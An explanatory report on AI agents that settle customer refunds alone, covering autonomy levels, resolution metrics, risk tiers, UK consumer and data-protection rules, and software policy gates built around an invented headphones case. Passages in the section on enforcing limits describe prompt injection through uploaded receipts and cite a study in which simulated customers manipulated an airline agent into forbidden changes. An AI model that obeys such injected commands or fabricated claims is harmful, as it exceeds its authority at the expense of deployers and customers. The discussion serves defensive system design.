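# AI agents that complete customer transactions alone: setting limits, keeping audit trails and assigning responsibility

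## How an AI agent completes a customer's request without staff

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal. In customer service, companies use agents to settle requests such as refunds, cancellations and account changes. Some companies let the agent handle a request from the customer's first message to the final database entry, with no employee acting on the case or approving it. This is called autonomous resolution, whether the agent grants or refuses the request. The deployer is the business that uses the agent, here the company serving the customer. A deployer that stops approving each case must decide in advance what the agent may do. It also needs a way to find out afterwards what the agent did and who has to correct a mistake.

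### What an agent consists of

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledged this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and listed common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Older kinds of software agent follow fixed rules and contain no language model. The newer kind is built around one, and four parts produce most of its behaviour.

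The model interprets text and generates the next step. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. A retailer's instructions might include the returns policy. Memory holds information from earlier in the conversation or from previous ones. Tools connect the model to other systems. A language model on its own only produces text, so to change anything it has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request to another system, such as "refund order 4471, £84". Ordinary software passes the request on and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to generate its next step. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or stops.

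IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent has permission to take, which depends mainly on its tools and on what each tool allows, such as reading a record but not altering it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose how to pursue its goal. It depends on the instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves less room for choice than a direction to use judgement, and on how much people are involved in the work. An agent can have a large action-space but little autonomy, as in IMDA's example of a programming agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step. A refund agent tends to have a small action-space and high autonomy. It may have half a dozen tools, most of which only look up information, but it can issue refunds without an employee's approval.

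### Four levels of human involvement

Engineers graded automation in this way long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. IMDA's scale for agents has four levels:

- Agent proposes, human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
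- Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves. The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure, for instance before a payment above a set amount.
- Agent operates, human observes. The agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

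Autonomous resolution belongs to the last level of IMDA's scale. The scale draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), which has one more level, where the agent leads the work but consults the user for expertise and preferences. At the paper's highest level, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

The scale does not quite fit customer service. In Feng and colleagues' version, the human is the agent's user, who in a programming tool is usually also the person in charge. With a refund agent, the customer and the deployer's staff are separate parties. A customer who types "yes, go ahead" consents to the outcome but does not approve it on the company's behalf. For the deployer's purposes, the level therefore depends only on how involved its own staff are.

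A deployer can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different kinds of cases. It can do this by setting an operating boundary, which is the set of cases, actions, amounts and conditions within which the agent may act without approval. The agent escalates cases outside that boundary, meaning it passes them to a person. For example, it can settle a small refund without approval and hand a large one to an employee.

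### The headphones case, step by step

In this invented example, a UK online retailer lets such an agent refund up to £150 per case, at most twice per customer in 90 days, and no more than £20,000 a day in total. A customer's £84 headphones stop working 24 days after delivery, and the customer writes to report the fault and asks to send them back.

1. The agent identifies the customer. It asks for an email address and order number, and a tool call checks them against the account.
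2. It retrieves the order. The order system returns the item, the price, the delivery date and the method of payment.
3. It classifies the claim. The retailer's policy treats faulty goods, late parcels and changes of mind differently, so the agent has to assign the message to one of these. No database holds the answer. The model infers it from the customer's words.
4. It applies the policy. The rule for faulty goods allows a refund, £84 is under the £150 limit, and neither the customer's earlier refunds nor the day's total stands in the way.
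5. It calls the refund tool. The payment system receives "refund order 4471, £84", sends the money and returns a confirmation.
6. It tells the customer the amount and when to expect it.
7. It closes the case, writing the outcome and the reason to the retailer's records.

Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, describes much the same sequence in *Autonomous Resolution*: the agent works out what the customer wants, gathers evidence, checks policy, carries out the action and confirms the result. Much of this is lookup and arithmetic, which conventional software has long done reliably. The third step is different because everything after it depends on a judgement about what a sentence means.

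In the version of the case where the agent makes a mistake, the customer's message mentions both a fault and a wish to return the headphones, but the agent classifies the claim as a change of mind. The retailer accepts change-of-mind returns only within 14 days, and 24 have passed, so the agent refuses, politely explains the rule and closes the case. UK law gives buyers of faulty goods a longer period, and the customer should have received a refund.

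Each step after the misclassification follows correctly from it, which makes the error hard to spot in the final message. The retailer's limits do not catch it either, because they all restrict money going out and the agent never calls the refund tool. The customer is still £84 worse off than the law intends, and the retailer has turned down a valid claim without any employee knowing. Such a case is easy to overlook under Intercom's definition, which sorts outcomes into informational ones, where the agent answers a question, and operational ones, where it changes a record and confirms the change. A refused refund looks like an informational outcome, even though the customer asked for action.

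### Resolution, deflection and approved suggestions

A company that wants to know how much its agent accomplishes has to count autonomous resolutions separately from deflections, in which the customer gives up or goes elsewhere without contacting staff. It also has to separate out cases where the agent drafts a reply or proposes a refund and an employee approves it.

Published metrics don't always separate requests an agent completed alone from those a customer abandoned or an employee approved. In Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, Intercom counts a conversation as deflected if Fin resolved it, or if the customer left before receiving an answer or after reacting badly to one. A high deflection rate can therefore include many angry customers. Dawn P explains to Intercom's clients in *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* that a reply an employee approved still counts as Fin's resolution, because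 the count depends on who sends the reply. This is a reasonable way to measure saved labour, but it doesn't measure how many cases were handled without a person's judgement.

Conversations are seldom marked "resolved" by a person who has checked the answer. Fin's reports include two kinds of resolution. A confirmed resolution requires a positive reply from the customer, and "Ok thanks" is enough. An assumed resolution requires only that the customer leaves without objecting or asking for a person. In the case of the wrongly refused headphones claim, a customer who trusts the retailer and types "ok, thanks" produces a confirmed resolution, and one who closes the window in disgust produces an assumed one. If the customer writes "that's not right" and then leaves, the conversation counts as deflected but not resolved, and if the customer asks for a human, it counts as escalated. The agent makes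 the same mistake in all four cases, but in the first two the mistake raises its score.

Intercom also offers a recontact rate, the percentage of conversations in which the same customer came back within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. This would reveal some wrong refusals, but not those where the customer believes the refusal or complains a week later.

The count of resolved tickets can fall sharply when a business reads the conversations itself. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post by an Intercom client, reports that Fin was involved in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved. The business judged that Fin had not solved nine of those 16. This is one small firm's anecdote from 2025 and is weak evidence of how often Fin errs today, but it shows how much two honest counts of the same tickets can differ.

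The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In mid-2026 Intercom stopped counting those in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because the client had told it to escalate that topic. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* illustrates the change with an invented company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. The resolution rate rises from 33% (250 out of 750) under the old rule to 50% (250 out of 500) under the new one, although Fin resolved the same number of conversations. Intercom's separate automation rate, which divides by all 1,000 conversations, stays at 25%. There is a case for the new rule, because it is unfair to count a conversation as a failure if the agent had no chance to answer. But the rule also lets a deployer raise its resolution rate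 by escalating hard topics early, so the rate is of little use without the share of conversations that the agent was free to answer.

### What companies report

Airbnb's public figures for 2026, which the company compiles itself, show the same difficulty. For the first quarter, Airbnb (2026) reported that among guests who contacted support through its AI assistant, over 40% of issues were resolved without a human agent, up from roughly a third in the previous quarter. For the second quarter, the trade publication CX Dive reported nearly 45%, again for inquiries that began with the assistant. Fortune (2026) reported the 45% as a share of user inquiries, without limiting it to those that began with the assistant.

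In November, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026), put the share of all issues settled without staff at about 40% in the third quarter, up from one-third in the second. The assistant probably improved between the two quarters, even though Fortune's figure for the second was 45%. Fortune's figure probably leaves out customers who never used the assistant, while Reuters' figures include them. If both second-quarter figures are right, and all the issues settled without staff went through the assistant, about three-quarters of issues began there.

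Airbnb's first-quarter announcement does not define a resolved issue or separate refunds and cancellations from questions answered. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how many transactions the assistant completes alone, though they are good evidence that it takes a large share of support work off staff.

Fin's *Resolution Rate*, an undated Intercom page, gives a higher figure, an average of 76% across all its customers. Intercom counts the resolutions itself, and its reporting rules accept a customer's silence as one. Sher notes that Intercom also bills clients by outcome, including resolutions. It therefore has a commercial interest in what counts as a resolution. Neither company's percentage measures how many of the decisions were correct.

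### The parties to a case

The customer sees one chat window with the retailer's name on it, but several organisations are usually behind it. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of Singapore lawyers, academics and company representatives, sorts those involved into seven types, which the headphones case can illustrate.

| Party | What it does | In the headphones case |
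|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model and builds in its general safeguards | The AI company whose model interprets the customer's message |
| Tool provider | Supplies the functions that the agent calls | The payment company that carries out refunds |
| Platform provider | Offers the environment for building agents | The software company on whose platform the agent was built |
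| System builder | Designs the agent: its added instructions, sequence of steps and choice of tools | A software supplier, or the retailer's own engineers |
| Deployer | Uses the agent in its business and sets permissions, limits and human oversight | The retailer |
| Customer | Deals with the agent and supplies the facts of the claim | The buyer of the headphones |
| Third party | Feels the effects without using the agent | A relative whose card paid for the headphones |

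IMDA offers these roles as archetypes, not legal categories, and one organisation can fill several. A retailer that builds its own agent is both a system builder and a deployer. A vendor such as Intercom may be both a platform provider and a system builder.

The agent may have wrongly refused the request because the model misread a plain sentence, because the system builder included the 14-day rule in the agent's instructions but left out the one for faulty goods, or because the retailer supplied a returns policy that didn't cover faults. The customer can't tell which, because they can see only the chat.

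## Choosing which requests the agent may settle alone

A deployer sets the operating boundary before any customer writes in, so it has to sort requests by type without knowing the individual cases. The retailer can foresee that some buyers of £84 headphones will describe a fault ambiguously, though not which ones, and it can estimate what a mistake would cost them.

### Sorting requests by risk

IMDA's framework for agentic AI, published as version 1.0 in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact. In version 1.0, impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how many things it can do, and whether its actions are easy to undo. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and contact with outside systems, which gives attackers a way in. In version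 1.5, the likelihood of error also rises with the complexity of the whole system, for instance when several agents interact, and with reliance on an agent that an outside supplier provides or runs, because the deployer sees less of what it does.

The scope of the action is a sensible starting point for a retailer. An agent that only reads an order record can mislead a customer, but it can't change the order. Once the agent can change something, reversibility matters too. IMDA notes in version 1.5 that a change may be hard to undo if it creates further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. A refund is hard to reverse because the retailer would have to ask the customer for the money back. The retailer can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying later, but only if somebody discovers the mistake, and in the headphones case nobody does.

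Value is the easiest property to measure, and the retailer's limits rely on it heavily. It is harder to predict what data a request will involve. For example, a customer returning a blood-pressure monitor may explain why they needed it, which gives the agent health information. Version 1.0 already covered access to sensitive data, and Version 1.5 adds that the risk grows if the agent can store such details between conversations.

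The clarity of the rule matters as much as the amount of money, since the headphones claim goes wrong at the one step that requires interpretation. IMDA's example of a harder task, given under task complexity in version 1.0, is applying a nuanced policy to requests from outsiders. If the rules are very clear, the task may not need an agent at all. IMDA notes in version 1.5 that conventional software with a fixed sequence of steps suits some tasks better. A customer who wants to cancel an unshipped order, for example, may need only a button.

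UK regulators also care about the customer's vulnerability and the legal effect of the decision, which IMDA's risk tables omit. Vulnerability depends on the customer, so the retailer can't assign it to a type of request in advance. The retailer can only have the agent escalate when a customer mentions, for example, a bereavement or having no money until payday.

The retailer might sort its requests as follows, treating the grant and the refusal of a refund as separate actions.

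| Action | Main considerations | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | Reads a record and changes nothing | Agent |
| Cancel an unshipped order | Clear rule; the customer can usually order again | Agent, or a button on the website |
| Change a delivery address | Reversible until dispatch, but a thief could use it to divert goods | Agent if the customer passes an identity check, otherwise an employee |
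| Grant an £84 refund for a fault | Small sum, hard to recover, needs some interpretation | Agent, within the spending limits |
| Refuse a refund when the customer mentions a fault | Affects a statutory right; an error may go unnoticed | Employee |
| Pay compensation for a ruined birthday | No fixed rule | Employee |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | Serious effect on the customer, often on uncertain evidence | Employee |

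In version 1.5, IMDA describes a deployment that sorts requests in much this way. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation software company, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. The company first scored every type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, how easily the action could be reversed and how feasible it was for a person to review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets and status inquiries. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a selection of the tickets the agent handled alone.

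Dayos's method applies to a retailer better than its results do, because an employee whose password reset has failed notices at once and reports it, whereas a customer may believe a wrongful refusal. Dayos also puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting someone access often means modifying a permission. A deployer needs to define such categories by what the agent changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can run an agent this way, but not that the requests are in the right tiers.

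Both versions of the framework recommend human approval for irreversible actions and give payments as an example. Taken literally, this means a person would have to approve even a £5 refund. IMDA also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval, but it doesn't explain how to choose that amount.

### When review pays for itself

A deployer can derive a threshold from the cost of errors and the cost of checking for them. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a proportion p of cases of some type, and each mistake causes a loss of L. Without review, the expected loss per case is pL. Now suppose an employee checks each case before the agent acts, at a cost of c, and catches a share d of the mistakes. The expected cost per case becomes c, plus p(1 − d)L for the mistakes that the employee misses. Review is worthwhile when:

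c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or more simply, p × d × L > c

If an agent gets 2% of requests wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and each review costs £4, the break-even loss per error is £4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = £250. Review saves more than it costs when a mistake would cost more than £250.

The loss can differ from the amount of the refund, and it can fall on the customer instead of the retailer. The retailer loses £84 if the agent pays a refund of that amount that it didn't owe, but the customer loses the £84 if the agent wrongly refuses it. A retailer that counted only its own losses would record the wrongful refusal as a gain, apart from any complaint that followed, and would see little reason to review refusals. L therefore has to include what customers lose, including their time, as well as the retailer's costs for complaints and lost business. If a mistake about a £150 refund causes another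 £100 of such costs, L reaches £250, which would justify the retailer's limit of £150 a case.

The break-even loss falls from £1,000 when the error rate is 0.5% to £50 when it is 10%. For a loss of £84, review becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes about 6%. The retailer therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate for each type of request, because an average over all requests can mislead. If the agent is almost always right about late parcels but wrong about one in five ambiguous fault claims, each £4 review of such a claim prevents over £13 of losses on average, while reviews of late parcels are mostly wasted.

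Reviewers can also become less accurate, because people who see mostly correct proposals tend to start approving them out of habit. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the break-even loss rises from £250 to £667. In version 1.5, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or alter the agent's actions and how long they take, because few changes or very quick approvals may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. Few changes may also mean that the agent makes few errors, so the retailer has to recheck some approved cases to find out which is true. The formula also leaves out the customer's wait for a reviewer and the correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, both of which make review less attractive.

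### Errors that repeat

The calculation works best when mistakes are isolated, but an agent's mistakes often share a cause. If the retailer left the rule on faulty goods out of the instructions, the agent may refuse every fault claim that arrives after the 14-day limit. Wrongly refusing 500 such claims, each worth £84, every month would cost customers £42,000 a month. The retailer would review none of these claims, because each one falls far below the £250 threshold when assessed alone with an error rate of 2%.

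The spending limits don't react, because they restrict only money going out, and the retailer's accounts may even look better than usual.

The 2% error rate is wrong for these claims because the agent gets all of them wrong, so a £4 review prevents an average of £67 in losses. But the retailer can't know the true rate until someone checks some of the cases. An employee who notices one wrongful refusal and traces it to the missing rule can prevent all the later ones, which is a good reason to sample closed cases even where reviewing every case would waste money.

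Human staff also repeat mistakes, particularly when the written policy is wrong, but in a team of twenty someone would probably question why the retailer was turning away people with broken headphones. An agent that follows the same instructions in every conversation does not provide that check.

### Spending limits and refusal alarms

Spending limits guard against the opposite mistake, paying refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. A limit per case restricts the loss from one bad decision, but a customer could still claim £149 every week. The limit of two refunds in 90 days holds that customer to £300 over the period. It doesn't stop a fraudster with fifty accounts, or a bad instruction that affects thousands of honest customers. The retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds for those cases. If that limit is £20,000, the agent can pay at most 133 refunds of £150 a day, or 238 of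 £84.

The limit on the agent's total payments should be based on normal spending. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, has a payroll agent that appears in version 1.5 of IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, its human resources director authorises a combined bank transfer of up to the base salaries plus a buffer, and sets separate caps on expense claims. A retailer can't add up its refunds in advance, but it can set the limit at its usual daily total plus a margin. If the agent normally refunds £6,000 a day, a £20,000 limit allows £14,000 in undue refunds before they stop. If the limit resets at midnight, the same loss can happen the next day, so someone should also investigate whenever the agent reaches it.

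A limit on the agent does not reduce what the retailer owes. A customer whose third purchase in 90 days breaks has as good a claim as anyone else. When a limit blocks a refund, the agent should escalate the case rather than refuse it, because automatic refusals would wrongly deny some valid claims. It should also keep the case open when no employee is available to approve a payment. IMDA advises in version 1.5 that systems should block actions by default in that situation. For a refund, this should mean that the retailer holds the money and tells the customer that the case is waiting for a decision.

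The retailer needs separate alarms for refusals. The 500 wrongful refusals come to about 17 a day, worth £1,400, and the retailer would see them if it tracked the number and value of refusals by reason and by product. A sudden rise after someone edits the agent's instructions would be suspicious. But if the rule was missing from the first day, there would be no rise, and the retailer would have to compare the agent's refusals with those its staff made before it introduced the agent.

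Another alarm can check single cases, using ordinary software to search for phrases such as "stopped working" in any conversation that the agent is about to close as a change of mind. It would flag the headphones claim. It would also flag some customers who write that nothing is broken and they just don't like the colour, but each false alarm costs only a £4 review.

The retailer could instead let the agent grant refunds alone but never refuse them. Reviewing 2,000 refusals a month would cost £8,000, much of it spent on customers who simply missed the deadline. It would cost less to send an employee only the refusals in which the customer mentions a fault. Reviewing the 500 claims in the example would cost £2,000 and, if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, save customers £33,600. The agent should also escalate when it can't establish who the customer is, when the evidence conflicts, or when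 the customer disputes the outcome, asks for a person or shows signs of vulnerability.

### What the CMA expects of a refund agent

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, accepts that businesses will use agents for this work. On 9 March 2026 it published guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that includes refunds among the uses it describes. The CMA holds a business responsible for an agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law.

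The guidance includes a refund example that closely fits the headphones case. In it, the CMA tells businesses to design the agent around customers' rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, and the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, which cover changes of mind. It also says that someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, checking in particular that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits. The reviewer should catch mistakes such as applying the 14-day limit for changes of mind to a faulty product.

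The guidance is less clear on whether an employee must approve each case. Elsewhere in it, the CMA tells businesses to have "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Engineers often use "human in the loop" for a person whose approval a system needs before it acts. If the CMA means the same, letting the agent settle any request alone would not meet its expectations. The purpose of the guidance gives this reading some support, because a review three weeks later comes too late for a customer who has already given up and bought new headphones.

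The other reading is that regular review of closed cases is enough. The sentence comes from a passage on monitoring performance, where the CMA also tells businesses to check "regularly" how well the agent is doing. In the refund example, the reviewer looks at exchanges with customers, which must already have happened. The CMA then describes a business discovering that its agent is "not always" applying the returns policy, which would be odd if an employee had approved every decision. The law firm HSF Kramer takes the example to mean human review "on a regular basis". The phrase "human in the loop" is itself imprecise, since IMDA uses it in version 1.5 both for approval before an action and for people who look for problems in an agent's logs.

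The second reading is more convincing, because approving every refund would remove much of the efficiency that the CMA says it wants businesses to gain. The reviewer still has to know the difference between the two sets of rights and read refusals as well as refunds. Reviews must also be frequent enough for the business to correct faults quickly, which the CMA considers especially important when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Even frequent reviews don't excuse an individual mistake, so the headphones customer still has a valid claim.

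### Solely automated decisions

A separate issue under data-protection law is whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision before it took effect. Most of the data-protection provisions of a new UK act came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*. The new provisions on automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, apply to decisions about a person that have a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement.

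A business may make such decisions, but it must tell people about them and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. If a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as health information, the business also needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual need or legal basis for the decision.

It is uncertain whether these rules cover the refused headphones claim. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a system doesn't make a decision when it automatically applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a business has decided to accept. The retailer's 14-day limit is a similar rule, but the agent had to work out what the customer meant before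 applying it, so the refusal probably does count as a decision.

It is harder to say whether the refusal is significant. The ICO's examples include a refused benefit, a refused credit application and a frozen bank account, all of which matter more to most people than £84. A customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect because it denies a statutory right, and a business could reply that the customer keeps the right and can still enforce it. The ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people may be significant for someone at risk. A business should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can identify the people at risk.

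These rules still apply to a retailer that regularly reviews its agent's decisions. The ICO says that human involvement must come before the business applies the decision, and that the person must have the training and authority to change it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough because they miss some decisions. The same weekly review could therefore satisfy the CMA while leaving nearly every refusal solely automated in the ICO's sense. That alone would not make the refusals unlawful, but the significant ones would need the safeguards.

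The ICO's position may still change. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and a code of practice with statutory weight is not likely to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, from August. In *AdTech 3.0*, a report of 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. It has also asked businesses for evidence on how they use agents. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance.

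The EU is stricter than the UK. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contract, legal authorisation and consent, and even then the business must provide safeguards, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The UK also allows a business to rely on its legitimate interests if the safeguards are in place. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the UK reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

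Token human involvement doesn't avoid the EU rule either. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) cites European guidelines that require human intervention to be meaningful. The European Commission had proposed changing Article 22, but the campaign group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change.

The largest recent penalty suggests that the riskiest decisions to automate are those that can take away someone's income. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, Uber had used software between 2018 and 2022 to deactivate drivers' accounts for low ratings or suspected fraud. The authority found that no person was meaningfully involved in these decisions,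 although drivers could lose their income. Uber has appealed.

Being refused an £84 refund is much less serious than losing a job. Having an account closed for suspected refund fraud could be much closer in seriousness, especially for a trader who sells through the retailer's site, so an employee should decide those cases. For ordinary refusals, it is simplest to offer the safeguards to every customer. The refusal message can state that software made the decision, give the reason, and link to an employee with the authority to change it. A customer who reads that the retailer treated the claim as a change of mind can then reply that the headphones are broken.

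## Enforcing the boundary in software

Once a retailer has chosen its operating boundary, it can write a limit into the agent's instructions, for example "never refund more than £150 without approval". It can also build the limit into a policy gate, which is software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call before it runs. The instructions make the agent likely to respect the limit, and the gate stops the refund if the agent tries to exceed it.

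### Why instructions are not enough

A language model receives its instructions as text, together with the customer's messages and the results of its tool calls. It may overlook a limit in a long policy, or accept a customer's claim that a manager has approved an exception. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding commands in material the agent reads, such as an uploaded receipt.

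In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested an airline's customer-service agent against simulated customers who invented reasons why they qualified for a change. The agent, restrained only by its instructions, made the forbidden change in 20% of attempts.

Developers can train a model to give the deployer's instructions priority over a customer's, which reduces bad calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that this training can't be the only protection, because a trained model still complies only most of the time and leaves no record of having applied a rule. The review recommends treating the model as a first filter and leaving the final decision to separate software.

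A gate receives the call "refund order 4471, £210" and compares the amount with the £150 limit. Nothing the customer types changes that comparison. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes one way to connect a gate, using a hook that holds every tool call until the gate returns a decision. It lists several products with such hooks in production, including LangChain and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents. An attacker may still get the model to request a refund, but the request goes through the same check as any other.

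The retailer should keep the limit in the agent's instructions too. An agent that hasn't been told the limit might promise a customer £210, then have to withdraw the promise when the software stops the call.

### One refund call through the gate

In the correct version of the headphones case, the agent sends the call "refund order 4471, £84". The gate first checks which agent sent the call and whether it is authorised to act for this customer. It then checks the order and the amount. If they are valid, it checks the running totals for the customer's recent refunds and for the day. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

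The order of the checks matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) puts authorisation first, then limits on the rate of calls, then cost accounting. If the retailer counted refunds before checking authority, an attacker could use up the £20,000 daily limit with thousands of invalid requests, and honest customers would have to wait.

The retailer's boundary might look like this as pseudocode, which the gate reads from top to bottom, stopping at the first line that applies:

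```
WHEN the refund agent calls refund(order, amount):

  # Identity and authority
  IF credential is invalid, expired or for another case      -> BLOCK
  IF order does not belong to the verified customer          -> BLOCK

  # Arguments and preconditions
  IF amount <= 0                                             -> BLOCK
  IF amount > price paid - earlier refunds on this order     -> BLOCK

  # Limits
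  IF amount > £150                                           -> HOLD
  IF customer has had 2 agent refunds in the last 90 days    -> HOLD
  IF today's refunds + pending refunds + amount > £20,000    -> HOLD

  OTHERWISE reserve the amount                               -> ALLOW
```

The gate should look up the price, the order's owner and any earlier refunds in the retailer's own systems, because the agent may get them wrong. Checking for earlier refunds also prevents a double payment if the agent repeats a call after a slow response.

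Suppose three calls arrive on a day when the agent has already refunded £6,000. The first is for the headphones, the second is for a £210 coffee machine, and the third is for a £30 kettle whose buyer has had two refunds from the agent in the past two months.

| Call | Authority and order | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £84, headphones | Valid | Within all three | Allow |
| £210, coffee machine | Valid | Over £150 | Hold |
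| £30, kettle | Valid | Third refund in 90 days | Hold |

The rules block calls that should never go through, such as a refund on another customer's order. They hold calls that may be right but exceed the agent's authority, so an employee can decide whether the retailer owes the £210 or the £30.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, also sends any payment that no rule permits to human review. The retailer's pseudocode requires a refund to pass every line, so an extra line can only tighten the boundary. *AESP* instead lets a payment through if any one of an agent's policies allows it. This suits a business that wants to grant a separate allowance for each supplier, but it means that adding a policy can never reduce what the agent may do. If the retailer added a £250 policy for a recalled kettle and forgot to restrict it to kettles, the coffee machine refund would go through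 as well. *AESP* therefore requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

A running total can be out of date when several calls arrive together. Suppose the day's total stands at £19,900 and two refunds of £84 reach the gate at the same moment. Each check reads £19,900, calculates a new total of £19,984 and allows the refund. The real total is then £20,068, which is £68 over the limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this a stale authorisation, because the facts change between the decision and the payment. This overshoot is trivial, but a customer with ten chat windows open could collect ten refunds before the limit of two takes effect. The last line of the pseudocode deals with this by reserving the amount. The gate has to check and reserve in one indivisible step, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

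### Permissions and identity

A gate is useful only if the agent can't reach the payment system by another route. The safest arrangement is for the gate, not the agent, to hold the payment company's credential, the secret that proves a caller's right to make payments.

The same reasoning applies to everything else the agent can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its work requires. Surapani and colleagues apply this to which tools an agent has, which arguments each tool accepts and how much data it returns. The retailer's refund agent needs no tool for closing accounts. Its refund tool can send money only to the original payment method, so an attacker can't supply a different bank account. Its order lookup can return one order instead of the customer's whole history.

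The lifetime of a credential also matters. Many systems use an API key, a fixed software password that works until someone cancels it. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and the system that receives it can't distinguish the agent from a thief. A short-lived credential expires within minutes, so a stolen one soon stops working. Surapani and colleagues point out that a time limit is imperfect because the credential may still be valid after the task has ended. The retailer should therefore issue a separate credential for each case and cancel it when the case closes.

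A credential can also specify its permitted use. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, commonly expresses permission as a broad category such as "refunds". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details such as the order number and an £84 limit. Companies have no shared vocabulary for these details. This is a small problem for a retailer that runs both the gate and the order system, but a larger one when its agent calls another company's service.

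Each agent also needs its own identity. Suppose the retailer's IT staff connect the agent through a customer-service supervisor's account. The supervisor can refund up to £1,000 and close customers' accounts, so the agent can too. If the agent misbehaves, the retailer can't suspend it without locking out the supervisor. If the supervisor changes the password, the agent stops working.

With a shared account, the payment system also records every refund under the supervisor's name, so when one is wrong, nobody can tell whether the supervisor or the agent made it. A dishonest supervisor could blame the agent for a theft. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The exact figure deserves some caution because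 it comes from an industry survey.

A separate identity shows which agent acted, but not on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues found that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents, ties every call to the agent's own role but doesn't carry the identity of the person the agent is serving. The retailer's credential should therefore identify both the agent and the customer's case.

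Narrow permissions become more important when authority passes from one agent to another in a delegation chain. If a refund agent asks a second agent to track a parcel, the second agent should receive permission to read that parcel's record and nothing more. If it received a copy of the refund agent's full credential, a fault in parcel tracking could trigger a refund.

### Where the rules go and how to write them

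Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for a gate, from beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A gate near the model can use more of the conversation, but the agent may be able to reach its tools without passing through it. A gate near the payment system is hard to bypass, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount. They favour several layers. For the retailer, the main gate belongs in front of the payment system, with the case details attached to each call, and a separate daily limit at the payment company can serve as a backup.

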